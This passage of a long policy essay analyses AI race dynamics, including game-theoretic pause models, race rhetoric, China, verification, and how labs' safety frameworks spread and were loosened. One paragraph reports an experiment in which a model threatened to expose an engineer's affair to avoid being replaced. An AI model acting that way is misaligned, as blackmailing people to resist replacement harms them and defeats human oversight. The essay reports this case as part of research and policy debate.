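If extinction is a real possibility, *C* could be far above 8.9, and then both states should stop out of self-interest. But the model understates the drawbacks of stopping. In its formulas, one of two states that pause still wins, with no delay and no danger, so a pause is closer to perfectly safe development than to a ban. A real moratorium would also postpone the benefits, and its safety would depend on how people used the time.

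Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly perceive *C* as high, citing the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. They leave out the later reversal, when the Paris summit dropped "safety" from its title and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

### How talk gets into the model

States and companies act on what they believe about these quantities, and a lab head can change their beliefs about the gap by saying that a rival is close, whether or not that is true. In the 2013 model, with *e* = 1 and all capabilities known, a top team with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster. If someone persuades the team that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%, even though its actual lead is still 0.5.

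Talk about the prize works in a similar way. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". An opinion column in The New Indian Express points out that this amounts to setting *W* at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. With equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable once *C* passes 1.6 if *W* is 1, or 0.8 if *W* is 0.7.

Claims about the other side's intentions may matter most. In the payoff table above, a state should pause if it thinks there is more than a 48% chance that its rival will pause too. An official who puts that chance at 60% will favour pausing. If a few speeches about a ruthless opponent that will never stop lower her estimate to 40%, she will favour racing. The rival's officials hear the same speeches, learn of her decision and lower their own estimates until they favour racing too, which makes the claim that they will not stop true.

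Talk of a race can only make the two states race if they put *C*, the harm from a catastrophe, between 1.6 and 8.9. If both put it lower, they race whatever anyone says, and if both put it higher, they pause. Lab leaders' warnings about extinction work against their talk of a race because they raise the states' estimate of *C*. Someone who says in one speech that AI could kill everyone and that China must not win is giving listeners reasons both to pause and to race.

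Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to treat the race narrative as a danger distinct from the race itself. They worried that either could lead developers to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict. They also recognised that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. The effect of the rhetoric is therefore hard to isolate, because people talk more about a race when there is one. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, went further in its introduction to a collection of essays on the subject, arguing that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

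### What people do in an artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race game and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice increased the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

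The two researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. People in the 90% group were no more careful than people in the 60% group, and a separate measure of each person's risk appetite did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants, and the most reliable was imitation. In their full models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

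The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead made Unsafe choices less likely, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of being ahead seems to disappear or even reverse. These findings were also exploratory, so researchers should repeat the experiment with the new predictions fixed beforehand.

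The imitation result fits the idea that race talk is self-fulfilling, since one player's risk-taking led the other to take risks. But Fernández Domingos and Han put every pair in a race under the same rules, so their experiment did not measure the effect of race talk. Measuring that would take a survey experiment in which some officials or lab employees read that a rival is close, others read the same facts without the rival, and both groups then decide how long to test a model. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab that cuts corners puts other people at risk.

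### Two races with nobody on the other side

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two historical cases in which brilliant people raced against an opponent who was not racing.

The first was the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and others urged the United States to build one because they feared that Germany would get there first. In June 1942 Hitler decided not to rush to build one, after his armaments chief and his physicists told him that it would take three or four years. The Manhattan Project continued, and in 1944 it consumed 0.4% of American economic output. The second was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total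 at four, when the United States had about forty. By then the United States had rushed to build missiles that would leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

In both cases a false belief about the gap led to real weapons, but the beliefs had different origins. The physicists inferred the German programme from good evidence, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms on which a bomb depends. In the missile case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped create the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

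Belfield and Ruhl write that the physicists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build its own bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Two mistaken races are therefore a good reason to check whether a rival is really racing, but they don't show how often such fears are wrong.

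A real arms race doesn't have to lower safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. During the Cold War, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He wanted designers to aim much lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use a supposed race with China to avoid such limits, and that unreliable AI in military systems would weaken the United States. The comparison is loose, because the superpowers were racing to build warheads and Starr was writing about power stations.

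### China

The most common argument in Washington is that the United States can't slow down because China won't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument to 2017, when China announced plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

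The argument for racing China works only if China is pursuing the same goal, is close enough to win, and the winner would gain something lasting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake.

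The evidence on whether China aims to build AGI is mixed. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore paths towards general AI, and the government has not tried to centralise the country's computing power, as a state-led push to build AGI quickly would probably require. However, a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. Chinese companies also state more ambitious goals than their government does. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

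Amodei, Huang and Trump want such different things that they should differ on the size of the American lead. Amodei needs a lead large enough to leave time for careful work, and he counts on export controls on chips to provide it. Trump's position works best with a small lead, because a country that is comfortably ahead has room for some rules. His 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, then calls for removing regulatory barriers. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips. It has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

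Amodei and Nvidia both describe AI development as a race, but they recommend opposite chip policies because they define winning differently. Amodei means reaching very powerful AI first, while Nvidia and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks mean having the world run on American technology. A race for market share gives companies far less reason to skip safety tests, since a buyer can switch back next year, but politicians who say "race" seldom specify which kind they mean.

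The New Indian Express column calls Amodei's September plan for pacing a Subversion document, because he wants the leader to slow down while chip controls hold the follower back. It says that in the model only a greater fear of catastrophe, not a cut in chip supply, will stop the follower. The formulas confirm this, but they also partly support Amodei, because a wide lead makes the follower's racing much less dangerous even though it doesn't stop it. If a leader ahead by 0.2 pauses while the follower races, the follower wins 38% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%. With a lead of 0.5, the follower wins 3% of the time and the risk falls below half a percent.

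It is doubtful that the United States has such a lead. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese labs are in dogged pursuit at a varying distance, and would probably reach superintelligence soon after any American lab did. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because there may be little lead to use. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because getting to superintelligence a few months before a rival isn't decisive unless the winner uses those months to disarm the rival.

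Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against the strong version while accepting its premises that superintelligence would be decisive and that states care most about survival. A state that believed this and saw itself losing would have strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finished. They therefore count war between great powers among the risks of racing, along with loss of control and damage to liberal democracy at home. I think this is the best reply to Aschenbrenner, because he can't answer it by insisting that the stakes are high.

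Some evidence also suggests that American race talk reaches Chinese listeners. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one second-hand remark, but it describes the mechanism the models depend on.

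### Could anyone check a speed limit?

Even states that both want to slow down need a way to know that the other has done so. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. Amodei's model for limiting it is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express column objects that a rate of self-improvement can't be counted the way satellites count missiles. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The column prefers the comparison with the 1963 test ban, which covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

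This is a strong objection to a limit that governments check from outside. Belfield and Ruhl add that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons and that advances in AI are easy to fake. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

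Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, so a cap on computing power would be easier to check than a cap on progress. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs. An inspector inside a lab could see much more, including what each training run was for and how much of the research was being done by AI systems. But it would be hard to get inspectors into a rival country's labs, where they would also be well placed to steal secrets.

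But verification doesn't have to be perfect. With equal states and the same settings as before, a state that puts the harm from a catastrophe at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. At 3 it needs to be 48% sure, and at 6 only 13%. The more both sides fear losing control, the greater the risk of cheating they can tolerate, so whether a crude count of chips is enough might depend on how frightened the two governments are.

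Inspections could also backfire. An inspector who counts chips to check an agreement also learns how strong each side is, and in the 2013 model this knowledge usually raises the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust. An agreement might get around this problem by having inspectors report only whether each side has kept to the limit, not how far below it they are.

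## How does one company's safety practice become an industry norm?

Sometimes one company takes a precaution and its rivals copy it, without a treaty or an inspector forcing them to. Anthropic's leaders base much of their case for the company on this pattern, called a "race to the top."

The spread of frontier safety policies is the best test of whether one company's safety practice can become an industry norm. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. But in the same period several labs, including Anthropic, loosened the most important rule in these policies, which was to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

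### How a practice spreads

Job candidates can help spread a safety practice from one company to another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

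This is Amodei's own account, and it supports his reason for running the company. He doesn't name a practice or a rival or say how often this has happened, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the dynamic on the whole but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise whatever they expect people there to like. That would give the companies they reject a false idea of what recruits want. The account is still plausible, because labs compete for a small pool of researchers and have good reason to find out why they lose them. Recruiters at the rejected companies could confirm or deny it, but Amodei quotes none.

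Rivals can also copy what a company publishes. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since installed similar ones. Copying takes less work because the first company has already done the research and made the mistakes. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that whatever safety practices frontier labs adopt are likely to become benchmarks for the rest of the industry, because these labs lead in capabilities, market share and resources.

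Governments can speed up the spread of safety practices by collecting them into a pledge and asking every company to sign on the same day, when a refusal would stand out. Laws also apply to companies that would never have volunteered.

Amodei admits that leading by example works best for the company in front, and that a careful company that takes the lead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration outweighs the benefit if Anthropic's own standard is still far too low, because competitors then race towards superintelligence while copying inadequate precautions. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can lead by example from second place, which weakens the argument for being first.

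In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink gave the standard account of how norms spread among states. In the first stage, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade states to accept a new standard. The norm reaches a tipping point when enough states accept it (roughly a third, by Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate) or when a few of the most important ones do. More states then join in a cascade, mainly because they want to look respectable to the others. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as has happened with women's right to vote in most countries.

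### From Anthropic's policy to California law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was a set of if-then promises. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", in wording that PC Gamer later quoted.

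OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared 90 days after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI graded its models from low to critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, with its own "critical capability levels", in May 2024. Anthropic says that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, although Google DeepMind took eight months.

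All three companies took the same basic approach of naming a dangerous ability, testing for it, and tying it to a safeguard. They differed, and still differ, on where to set the thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses them. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "Critical" threshold at a superhuman AI research scientist, or at progress five times as fast as in 2024 and sustained for several months. OpenAI's threshold is much harder to reach, but the consequence is harsher. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic promises ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own work, and an outside review.

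On 21 May 2024, days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies from three continents had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Samsung, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Three labs had already chosen to publish safety frameworks, and now every signatory publicly promised to publish one before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each also promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

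The governments set no penalty for breaking the promise made at Seoul to publish a safety framework, and some companies didn't keep it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the Paris deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed at Seoul, had none either.

Legal requirements came in 2025. The EU's code of practice, published in July, is voluntary, but it shows developers how to meet binding duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53, signed in September after heavy lobbying, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

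| Text | Who sets the danger thresholds | What should happen if safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or take other protective steps |
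| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company | Do not develop or deploy the model |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Each company, which must justify them to the EU's AI Office | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Each company | Whatever the company's own framework requires |

Lawmakers required companies to have a safety framework but let them decide what counts as too dangerous, so a company with low standards can comply by writing those standards down.

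Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Yet both have published their own frameworks, so they evidently objected to the European rules and not to publishing a framework. Companies with no framework are better evidence of where the norm stops. Among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute examined, these were Mistral and three Chinese companies.

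A law that holds companies to their own safety commitments gives them a reason to word those commitments carefully. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and says it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May, and said that its Preparedness Framework covers internal practices beyond what the law requires. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as making one submission for the law and another "for real". If he is right, only the minimum has become binding under the law, and companies can revise their more ambitious promises as easily as before.

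### Exceptions for careless rivals

Companies have also weakened their policies in similar ways. The most common change lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has none, and Anthropic had this exception first. In its 2023 policy, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor on course to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund found that the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did.

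In April 2025, OpenAI added its exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

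The press paid more attention to OpenAI's clause than to Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI's was stricter in one respect, because it required a rival to have released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on track to build one. Both are weak in that the company that would benefit from the exception decides whether the conditions are met.

The same update changed OpenAI's rule for releases. Fortune (2025) contrasted the old promise not to release anything above "medium" risk with a new willingness to release "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps. The rules differ less than this suggests, because in 2023 OpenAI graded the risk that remained after safeguards, while under the 2025 version it grades the model's capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. But the new wording is vaguer about how good the safeguards must be.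 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog AI Lab Watch, described the structure as improved but complained that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework because it said persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. It left the risk to its terms of use and misuse investigations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, noting that the old "Critical" level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Terms of use seem like the wrong way to handle such a model.

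### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed language implying it would pause. Its main reason was the collective action problem that also underlay Amodei's January case against slowing down. If a careful developer stops alone, careless ones set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

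Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and passing them doesn't prove that a model could really help someone build a weapon. Longer laboratory studies finish only after newer models are out. US policy had shifted from safety towards competitiveness. And some safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later models, such as security against the most capable states, may be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Williams and Freund add that, according to the new policy's defenders, a pledge to pause gives a company an incentive not to admit it has reached the threshold.

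Anthropic replaced the pledge with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promised to keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards, publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are overall. It also still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it hasn't yet matched them.

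These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pledge to stop would set a company back most in such a race, and Anthropic no longer makes one. The promise to delay with a clear lead is less demanding, since a company that is well ahead can wait without losing first place. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones advance, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before the pledge was tested.

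The critics disagree about how much this matters. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, said that companies had once promised to release systems only with adequate safeguards and now planned to release them even if that was "demonstrably unsafe". The escape clause had always made the old pledge conditional, but many people thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

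Williams and Freund were themselves critical at first, but changed their minds. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They think the company could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and offered more transparency. They prefer the last option, but they don't think Anthropic has done enough. It still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Outside review is required only when a report on an extremely capable model has significant redactions. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government veto over releases, which partly answers their criticism.

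The argument for candour is partly persuasive, because a promise that a company won't keep misleads the people who rely on it. But breaking the old pledge would have embarrassed Anthropic, and a real pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and defends going ahead, that will attract much less notice.

Anthropic has also been revising the policy faster. It issued four versions in the 29 months before version 3.0, then five in less than five months, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, and the board has to approve each new version. But outsiders who want to hold the company to its rules first have to check which version is in force.

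OpenAI's 2025 framework still required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Weeks earlier, it had disbanded the Preparedness team that assessed the most serious risks and divided the work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian technology site's report based on the Financial Times. Some revision was necessary because the 2025 text had left the Critical safeguards undefined. The important question is whether OpenAI will keep the rule to halt now that it could apply to a real model.

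Finnemore and Sikkink's stages fit the early part of this history quite well. Anthropic acted as the norm entrepreneur, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the companies whose agreement mattered most, and the Seoul summit looks like a cascade, with companies signing because it would have looked bad not to. The later part fits only if publishing a framework and stopping when it isn't safe to continue count as separate norms. Companies have largely accepted the duty to publish, and legislators have written it into law. The duty to stop never got past the second stage, and the company that had promoted it most was among those that abandoned it. Finnemore and Sikkink were writing about states, which can usually adopt a norm without losing their place to a neighbour that doesn't, whereas a lab that stops alone may lose its customers within months.

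### How outsiders grade the policies

The most detailed independent comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each final score is the average of the reviewers' grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

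| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic's framework still has the best grade after version 3.0, because the reviewers found it the most detailed on thresholds, risk levels and accountability. Yet one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Axios headlined its report on the index *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

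The reviewers complained most about who has the power to enforce the frameworks. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards. At Google DeepMind it was unclear who could halt a release without the executives' consent, and xAI had no defined decision-maker. Few thresholds were numerical, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had crossed one. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and the testers finished only after a period of broad use by staff. A framework that governs releases would not have caught a problem during that period.

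The previous edition, from December 2025, covered eight companies, and Fortune (2025) reported that few of their grades rose above a C. Between the two editions, Meta's overall grade improved, those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its new score is 0.02 below the value of a C+, and another passage of the same report still gives it a C+. The Institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so a company could lose marks without changing its safety policy.

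The Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge. Companies' grades depend partly on whether they answered its survey and endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that thinks the Institute's fears are exaggerated will therefore score lower even if its precautions are good. But the panel's preferences can't explain the whole ranking, because four of the nine companies have published no framework, which readers can check without relying on the grades.

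The grades are also a poor measure of compliance. The Institute says it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The clearest case of a framework changing a company's conduct comes from Anthropic itself, which says it built better classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard and switched on the safeguards in May 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much of that work the company would have done anyway.

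### Copying or common pressure?

The other labs may have followed Anthropic, as the order of publication suggests, or they may all have been responding to the same events. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, had been developing the idea of responsible scaling policies and promoting it to labs in 2023. The British government, preparing for its November summit, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including scaling policies. By late October, OpenAI had announced a Preparedness team and said it was working on a policy of its own. Several labs would probably have produced something similar even without Anthropic, because the government was asking for such policies and ARC Evals was supplying the design.

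A framework's details are better evidence of influence than its publication, because outside pressure explains why a company publishes a framework but seldom why it borrows a particular feature. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its use of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In the next footnote, it credited Meta's framework with helping to inform its criteria for which risks to track. These acknowledgements show that OpenAI's staff read and used parts of the other companies' policies. They also show that a company can have influence without leading on safety, since Meta ranks well below OpenAI on the index.

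The evidence on the retreat has the same problem. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own policies without matching its transparency. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added their exceptions for careless rivals a year earlier, so version 3.0 can't explain those. Anthropic's broader escape clause of October 2024 came before both and could have served as a model. The exceptions could also have come from pressures that all three companies faced by then, with more competitors close behind them and governments losing interest in safety. If the race to the top is real, exceptions should spread between companies the same way precautions do, and a company that claims credit for spreading its precautions has to accept some responsibility for spreading its exceptions.

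Even with Anthropic's newer practices, an outsider can't easily tell whether other companies are following its example or the law. Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports in February 2026, when, according to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. By late 2026, Mowshowitz was praising risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google. This could be the race to the top, but SB 53 and the EU code already require developers to report much of the same information to regulators.

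## How much influence do researchers and employees have?

Safety frameworks work only if people inside the labs run the tests honestly and object when the results are bad. Those people can pressure their employer by leaving, speaking out, or refusing to certify that a system is safe. Since 2023 they have won a lot of public attention and some new protections for staff, but cases in which they slowed a lab down are much harder to find.

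### Leaving, speaking and signing off

Resignations hurt an AI company because few people know how to train a frontier model. In June 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers who resign often join a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. Dylan Scandinaro left safety research at Anthropic to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness in February 2026, according to VKTR. By August OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, so a senior safety job doesn't guarantee influence.

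The threat to leave is stronger when many employees make it together. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023, but their aim was to make the board bring back Altman, whom it had just fired.

Researchers can also frame a danger through the experiments they choose to run and publish. In one Anthropic experiment, a model in a fictional company threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Framing a danger this way is fair if researchers describe the set-up, though many people who remember the blackmail will forget that the company was fictional.

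Certification matters because a lab with a safety framework needs somebody to confirm that a model meets it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's testers had about a week to examine GPT-4o, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A tester in that position can object, but executives can overrule her or ask a colleague to sign off instead, and outsiders seldom learn about such refusals.

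Lab employees who persuade their company to slow down may make themselves poorer, which discourages them from trying. They receive part of their pay in shares, which become theirs only after a set period. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

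Confidentiality agreements limit what employees can reveal, and even people who speak for themselves tend to be careful. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he said that he was speaking only for himself and that he had shown the post to the company's communications staff before publishing it.

A lab can also replace most of the people who leave. If the most cautious researchers resign, their successors may worry less about safety, which is a common argument for staying.

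### The pause letter and Hinton's departure, 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months, to be imposed by governments if the labs refused. Many of the best-known signatories, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worked at universities, so they couldn't put pressure on the labs by refusing to work. No major lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a pause might not have disrupted the company's work much, but it still didn't agree to one.

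Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May. He was 75 and already famous, so he risked less than a junior researcher would have. He made no demands of Google and said it had behaved responsibly. The company presented its next large language model, PaLM 2, nine days after the news of his departure broke.

His departure had more effect outside Google. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Hinton had no public backlash against AI to draw on, so his warning had to persuade people on its own merits. By the end of the month he was the first signatory listed on the extinction statement, and in June the British government announced the first AI safety summit. Hinton probably helped, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter had all appeared in the previous six months, so his share of the credit is impossible to determine.

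### Superalignment and the right to warn, 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI published no schedule for handing it over and gave outsiders no way to check that it had.

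Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team included some of the most respected safety researchers in the field, and OpenAI had made its promise publicly, but the team's leaders still couldn't make the company keep it.

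The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, had refused to sign, though he put his shares at about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within days of the report OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former staff from the promise. This is the clearest case of employees changing a lab's conduct, since the rule had stood for years and nobody in government had objected to it.

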